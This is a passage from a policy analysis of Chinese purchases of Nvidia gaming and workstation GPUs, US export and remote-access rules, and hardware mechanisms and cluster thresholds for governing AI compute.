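IAPS expected data-center GPUs to train large models three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. It expected a stockpile of consumer cards to equal at most about a fifth of China's own supply. Such a stockpile could reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model using as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use.

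Purchases in 2026 have already exceeded the cautious baseline. IAPS thought a well-funded effort might collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, but Chinese companies reportedly bought more than a million in one year. The RTX Pro 5500 orders look like the massive-investment scenario, since the buyers are ordering legally and with little concern about the American reaction. So far, Nvidia's production has limited deliveries more than BIS has.

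The forecast about GPT-4 looks reasonable. Even the 60,000 cards expected by early 2027 could complete a training run of GPT-4's size, about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, in six weeks if one company had them all and used Puro-2B's mixture of FP8 and BF16. The speed forecast for 2025 is consistent with the H100, whose peak speed is about 3.3 times that of the RTX Pro 5500. Rubin is already about 13 times as fast as the RTX Pro 5500 in BF16 and 29 times as fast in FP8.

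The price advantage that IAPS expected has disappeared. At current prices, the RTX Pro 5500 offers about two-thirds as much theoretical performance per dollar as an H100.

Whether the cards will stay below a fifth of China's domestic supply depends on deliveries. The reports that Chinese chip output doubled in 2026 do not give a total, but the forecast implies a minimum for each case. To be five times as large as the imports, China's stock of its own chips would need to reach

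- 90,000 H100-equivalents if China receives 60,000 cards,
- 1.5 million if it receives 1 million,
- 9 million if it receives 6 million.

China can probably meet the first condition. Meeting the last would take about five times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which seems unlikely because Huawei has trouble supplying its own customers. If most of Nvidia's planned production went to China, the cards would therefore probably add much more than IAPS predicted.

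IAPS correctly predicted that major efforts to buy consumer cards would depend mainly on whether China could make enough chips of its own. It also named two other influences, smuggling and access to foreign cloud services, and the United States acted against both in late 2026.

### Smuggling and checks on buyers

The full RTX 5090 is faster than the versions made for China, so it is worth smuggling even though buyers can order other cards legally. Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that US prosecutors accused the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. The case names both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

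The total includes whole servers, so the number of gaming cards is unclear. $300 million spent only on RTX 5090s would have bought 150,000 cards at the launch price or 39,000 at the November 2026 price. Even the upper estimate is small compared with the legal orders, though it is similar to the first expected deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500.

Retailers have also begun to check buyers. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reports that a customer who bought a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 from Micro Center, an American chain of computer stores, had to show identification, have a driver's license scanned and sign a declaration that the computer would stay in the United States. Buyers are also asked on the form to name the end user if that is someone else. The store manager said the procedure was two days old.

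The declaration creates a record that investigators could use, and it may deter people who buy cards for an exporter. Its legal force is unclear. TechSpot notes that the buyer could sell the computer years later to someone who exports it. Other customers said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had already bought one. Such a limit would do more than the declaration to prevent bulk purchases, but the evidence is a few customers' reports on Reddit about one chain.

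These measures resemble the improved-enforcement scenario, but they apply to the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Access to the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, resembles the massive-investment scenario. IAPS treated the two scenarios as alternatives, but in 2026 the United States has elements of both. Stricter checks on the RTX 5090 may simply increase demand for the RTX Pro 5500.

### The rule on remote access

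Chinese companies also developed models on advanced Nvidia GPUs that they rented in foreign data centers. They could legally rent even chips that could not be shipped to them, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014.

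Owning such chips abroad was harder for Chinese companies. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were. Renting chips from a foreign operator avoided this requirement.

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule that restricts such rentals, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

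Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. An exporter now needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that controlled AI chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which corresponds to about

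- 760 H100s or H200s,
- 86 Rubin GPUs.

At 35% utilization in BF16, 760 H100s could perform about 2×10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days, a fifth of the EU AI Act's threshold. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for many experiments and for training moderately large models, but not for a frontier run.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has, or builds them into foreign-made equipment. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might be diverted. US-based companies are exempt from this last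 requirement but must accept reporting by the exporter.

The rule probably does not cover the RTX Pro 5500. It applies to chips on the control list for advanced computing, and a workstation card with a TPP below 4,800 should not be on it. If the rule did cover the card, about 2,500 of them would reach the limit, and Weimob's planned cluster would have almost twice as much computing power as the rule allows without a license. A Chinese company that loses access to 10,000 rented H100s could therefore try to replace them with RTX Pro 5500s. It would need about 33,000 to match the H100s' peak speed. For a large training run it might need 58,000, which is roughly the entire supply expected by early 2027.

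The rule may already have increased demand. Reported orders rose from over 6 million on October 20 to over 10 million on December 2, and the rule was published between those dates. 정 also connects the purchases to the loss of rented computing. But the training tests, or buyers' efforts to secure a larger share of a limited supply, may have contributed to the rise. The first 6 million orders came before the rule was published, though some companies may have ordered early in anticipation of it, since Wiley describes it as long awaited.

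For at least the first months of 2027, Chinese companies could lose more computing power abroad than they gain from permitted cards at home. Operators abroad may have to cut off large Chinese customers in February, when Nvidia will have barely started commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500.

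## Limits built into cards, and limits on clusters

An export rule takes effect when a card is sold or shipped, so it cannot stop a company from later collecting gaming cards that individuals bought legally and putting them in servers. After the sale, limits built into the card and rules for anyone who connects many cards might still work.

In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would keep chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train powerful models. Chips with such a feature might have qualified for an exemption. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) took up the request in January 2024. The same month, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that export controls have to be very broad to work on their own, which hurts American companies, and that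 on-chip mechanisms could help.

BIS does not appear to have created the exemption. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) was still urging the Commerce Department to define features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. The major chip rules since then have relied on speed, memory bandwidth, quantities and conditions on buyers.

The table compares four mechanisms as they would apply to gaming cards.

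| Mechanism | What it checks | Where it runs | Cost to gamers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced AI speed | nothing, or the type of calculation | chip, firmware or driver | slower AI features | buyers can use more cards |
| Fixed set | which chip is at the other end of a link | link controller and firmware | small, unless it slows PCIe | some training needs little communication |
| Location verification | how quickly a card sends a signed reply | firmware and outside servers | internet connection, some privacy | location says nothing about use |
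| Renewable license | whether the owner has valid permission | firmware and protected memory | card may stop working | owner can tamper with the card |

### Slower AI arithmetic

Nvidia already slows AI work on gaming cards. It halves their speed when they accumulate results in 32-bit precision, and it cut the RTX 5090D's AI speed by 29% to meet the export limit. Fixed caps like these work without detecting what the card is running, so the owner cannot avoid them by disguising a training run as a game.

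A much stricter cap would hurt gamers more. If Nvidia cut tensor-core speed to a tenth, the cluster for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would grow from 67,000 RTX 5090s to 670,000 at the same efficiency. But the cut would also slow DLSS and many programs that edit video or generate images, because they run on the tensor cores too. Nvidia could instead slow only calculations that games rarely need, such as those with 32-bit accumulation, but developers who learned to train well in FP4 would then escape most of the limit.

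The alternative is to detect a particular use and slow only that. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. In February it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the speed of mining Ethereum, then the main currency mined on graphics cards. The driver detected mining by recognizing its calculations. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone from removing the limiter. In May it added a limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, while cards already sold kept their full mining speed.

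The limiter lasted little more than a year. In March 2021 Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. Mining programs later recovered part of the lost speed on the other cards, and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter reduced mining speeds for much of the period when it mattered.

AI training would be harder to detect than mining. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm, which looked nothing like a game. AI developers can change the model, the precision and the size of the matrices, and games also multiply matrices when they use DLSS. The owner of a large cluster would also have more to gain than a miner from removing a limit. At the November 2026 price, 67,000 RTX 5090s cost about $515 million. If a limiter halved their speed, the owner would have to spend that much again to make up the loss, or pay engineers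 to defeat the limiter.

Limits closer to the chip seem to last longer. The Puro-2B team removed Nvidia's software block on direct transfers between gaming cards, but still trained at the halved accumulation rate, a limit Nvidia has used since at least 2020. The team would have had good reason to bypass that limit too if it had known an easy way.

### A fixed set of partners

RAND's "fixed set" idea would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips chosen in advance, such as those in the same server. Before opening a fast link, the chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chip at the other end. Connections to all other chips would be too slow for large training runs. The owner could use each group at full speed but could not combine groups into a large cluster.

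The idea fits data-center GPUs with NVLink better than gaming cards, which communicate only over PCIe. In a standard transfer, a gaming card sends data to the host computer's memory and cannot detect whether the data will go on to another card. An effective limit would therefore have to slow the card's PCIe connection.

That might affect gamers less than it seems. A game mostly sends data to the card, and the finished picture leaves through the monitor cable, so Nvidia could slow only the data going back to the computer. A limit of 1 GB/s would still interfere with some recording software and with laptops that send frames back through the main processor, because uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames per second takes about 2 GB/s.

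The next table gives estimates of how a 1 GB/s limit would affect four AI workloads on RTX 5090s, using the model sizes and speeds from earlier calculations.

| Workload | Time to send data | Time for the other work |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, every layer split across 8 cards | 38 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| The same model as an 8-card pipeline | 0.07 seconds per handoff | 0.3 seconds |
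| Puro-2B's gradient exchange on 24 cards | 7.7 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Inference with a trillion-parameter model on 16 cards | 0.2 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |

The limit would rule out tensor parallelism, which a dense model suited to 10²⁶ FLOP would need on these cards unless developers kept its training state in host memory. Puro-2B's run would take at most about 60% longer, and inference would hardly slow down. Developers could also exchange gradients less often, as they do when training over the internet. A fixed set would therefore make frontier-scale pretraining much harder on gaming cards but have little effect on most other AI uses.

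### Checking where a card is

Location verification is meant to catch smuggling. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that methods based on signal delay looked most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how they work:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that proves its identity.
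3. The server measures how long the reply takes.

No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. A reply from Guangzhou in southern China, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through optical fiber. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot speed it up. To make a smuggled chip seem nearer, the owner would have to extract its secret key and use it on a machine close to the landmark.

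The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median location accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for a best case of about 20 miles. Both are normally accurate enough to identify the country, except near a border, but not to distinguish a gamer's home from a data center across town.

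The system would be fairly cheap to build. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. The chips can already communicate, so Nvidia would only need to update their firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation says that a small team has demonstrated the method on an H100, and that an update should in principle also work on chips already exported. But people who smuggled a chip have little reason to install the update, and unless the chip stops working without it, the only sign of a problem is a missing reply.

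Missing replies would be common for gaming cards, because many people play offline, keep old cards in drawers or sell them to strangers. Owners would also have to let a manufacturer or government learn roughly where they live, although online games and stores already learn this from internet addresses. A location check could help catch smuggled RTX 5090s, but it would not affect RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese companies buy legally and use in China.

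### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

The U.S. Chip Security Act would require such checks for many exported AI chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (December 9, 2026) reported that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defense bill and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Sellers and buyers could comply through location signals, regular inspections, or periodic confirmation from a trusted company that it still controls the chips. The amendment does not oblige the department to require a kill switch, a limit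 on where the chip works, or a physical change to the hardware for location checks.

The amendment also excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This exempts gaming cards, and also workstation cards if BIS accepts that they fit that description. The original bill, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, defined covered chips by their export classification, which would probably have included the RTX 5090 because its TPP exceeds 4,800. By August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) had exempted products not marketed for AI data centers. If the final law keeps the exemption, exporters will have to track an H200 but not the three or four RTX Pro 5500s that match its peak speed.

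The defense bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of "Blackwell-caliber" chips to China for at least 18 months. The RTX Pro 5500 workstation card has a Blackwell chip but is much slower than that generation's data-center products. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Blackwell as a generation ahead of the H200, which suggests that the ban is aimed at the faster products. Whether it also covers the RTX Pro 5500 will depend on the technical definition of "Blackwell-caliber."

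The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

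Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the condition and location of GPUs, supports Foster's account. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an optional service for data-center operators. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a list of models, according to Voltgrid News.

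The tool does not appear to cover gaming or workstation cards. Nvidia describes it as a service for data-center GPUs and CPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists support for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, with cryptographic proof of identity only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The RTX 5090 also has a Blackwell chip, so Nvidia may be able to extend the tool to gaming cards, but it has announced no plan to.

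### Licenses that expire

A renewable license would give a regulator the most control over a card after its sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a version called offline licensing. The regulator signs a license for one chip and a fixed amount of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature, records the license number so the owner cannot reuse the license, and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until the owner loads a new license, which can come from a file, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

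To support licensing, the chip has to reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, block downgrades to older versions, and store the license record where the owner cannot change it. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features, so a firmware update might add licensing to existing chips within a year. But someone with the right equipment could still attack the hardware directly.

Gaming cards would be especially exposed to tampering. Chinese workshops already move gaming GPUs to new circuit boards and load modified firmware to add memory. The licensing system would also put other owners at risk, since an attacker who gained control of it might be able to disable millions of cards at once.

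Licenses that limit hours of use also don't cleanly separate gaming from AI. Someone who plays for three hours a day uses the card for 270 hours in 90 days, while a card in a training cluster runs for all 2,160. If every card came with a license for 300 hours, a company could complete the same training run with 7.2 times as many cards. For 10²⁶ FLOP, that means about 480,000 RTX 5090s instead of 67,000. This is a serious obstacle, but Chinese companies reportedly bought more gaming and workstation cards than that in one year. Counting tensor-core operations instead of hours would work better, because most of a game runs on the ordinary cores.

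All four mechanisms are hard to apply to cards already sold, because owners can decline an update that makes their cards worse. A limit that Nvidia built into new cards from 2027 would do little about the million cards that Chinese companies have already bought. As a milder form of pressure, IAPS suggested that manufacturers void the warranty and refuse software updates for consumer cards used in data centers in countries of concern. That would work on older cards too, but only if the manufacturer found out where they were.

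### How many gaming cards make a regulated cluster

A rule on clusters avoids most of the burden on gamers, because almost none own dozens of cards. The strictest well-known proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 sets the threshold at the computing power of 16 H100s, counting chips that are in the same place or work together over a network. Owners of anything larger would have to keep the chips in declared facilities open to monitoring. The draft also says that "AI chips" may include hardware designed for other purposes but effective for AI, so gaming cards could count.

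The number of gaming cards that equals 16 H100s depends on the measure. By TPP it is

16 × 15,832 / 6,704 ≈ 38 RTX 5090s

and by BF16 training speed

16 × 989.5 / 209.5 ≈ 76 RTX 5090s

The two results differ by a factor of two because TPP counts the RTX 5090's fast FP4 arithmetic. The 96 cards that trained Puro-2B exceed the threshold by either measure, since they equal about 41 H100s by TPP and about 20 by training speed. The next table gives the number of cards that match 16 H100s by several measures, including memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference.

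| Card | By TPP | By BF16 training speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 30 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| RTX Pro 5500 (probable) | 54 | 54 | 39 |

TPP and training speed agree for the workstation cards, because Nvidia has not halved their accumulation rate (or, for the RTX Pro 5500, probably has not). A regulator concerned about training could use the BF16 speed with 32-bit accumulation for all cards. TPP is more cautious because it accounts for possible improvements in FP4 training, but it would bring RTX 5090 clusters under the rule at half the size that the BF16 measure would.

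Earlier American thresholds were much higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with fast networking that were capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The order did not specify a precision. In BF16, the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s or 477,000 RTX 5090s. If each chip runs at its fastest precision, it equals about 51,000 H100s or 60,000 RTX 5090s, which makes the two chips look almost equally powerful. A threshold in operations per second therefore needs to specify the precision or, like TPP, account for the bit length.

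The November 2026 rule on remote access falls in between, at a combined TPP of 12 million. That allows 760 H100s or about 1,800 RTX 5090s, but matching the BF16 speed of those H100s would take about 3,600 RTX 5090s. The TPP limit is therefore stricter here on gaming cards than on the H100s they would replace.

### Finding the clusters

An inspector could not find a cluster at MIRI's threshold by its power use. The 76 RTX 5090s that match 16 H100s in training speed draw 44 kilowatts, about as much as 35 households. They fit in ten servers, which would go unnoticed in an ordinary office building. If the agreement used TPP and counted gaming cards, an internet café with 40 high-end gaming computers would also exceed the threshold, as would the machines some film studios use to render effects.

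Large purchases leave better evidence than electricity use does. Weimob and Tansun announced their orders for thousands of RTX Pro 5500s because both had to keep investors informed. Nvidia also knows more about its largest buyers than it used to. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that the company now requires neoclouds to name their customers and say how much capacity each one needs. But 76 gaming cards are few enough to buy from shops and private sellers, and requiring buyers to make declarations at checkout does little to prevent that.

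Network equipment is another clue, because a gaming-card cluster large enough for a frontier run needs thousands of network ports, and only a few kinds of customer order that much equipment. Transformer's article on decentralized training similarly points out that companies splitting a run between large sites need fiber-optic cables to join them, which take conspicuous construction work. A cluster of ten servers, however, needs only one switch of a kind that many businesses buy.

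Network traffic is harder to use as evidence. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for split training runs by monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses. But they note that a developer could disguise the pattern by lengthening the interval between synchronizations.

A low threshold can still be useful even when small clusters are hard to find, because no small cluster can train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At Puro-2B's speed, 76 RTX 5090s would need more than 200 years for 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in 90 days while keeping every site within the threshold, a developer would need about 4,600 sites with 350,000 cards in total, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much efficiency is lost when training is spread across sites. Each site would also need about 18 terabytes of host memory to hold a copy of a dense model suited to the run. An inspector could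 discover the project by finding only a few of those sites, or one employee willing to disclose it.

The case is weaker for smaller models and for inference. A cluster just below the threshold could train another Puro-2B in about two weeks to a month, depending on the measure. Sites that run copies of a finished model do not need to communicate with each other. A threshold of 10,000 H100s also would not cover the 5,000-card cluster that Weimob plans, which equals about 1,500 H100s in peak speed.

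Regulators therefore have to choose between missing such clusters and supervising many harmless ones. With a limit of 16 H100s, two ordinary eight-GPU servers would reach it, so universities, hospitals and small companies would have to register and might have to let inspectors see confidential work. MIRI accepts this burden because it expects the computing needed for dangerous models to keep falling. A limit of 10,000 H100s would affect very few organizations, and those would be the easiest to find. Reaching that limit with RTX 5090s would take about 24,000 cards by TPP or 47,000 by training speed, and the cards alone would draw 14 to 27 megawatts.

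Any such rule also needs a government willing to enforce it where the cards are. The United States can set conditions for exporters and inspect sites at home, but it cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data center full of legally purchased workstation cards without China's consent. This is why MIRI proposes an international agreement. Without one, the United States can count the cards its companies sell to China but has to guess how their owners connect them.
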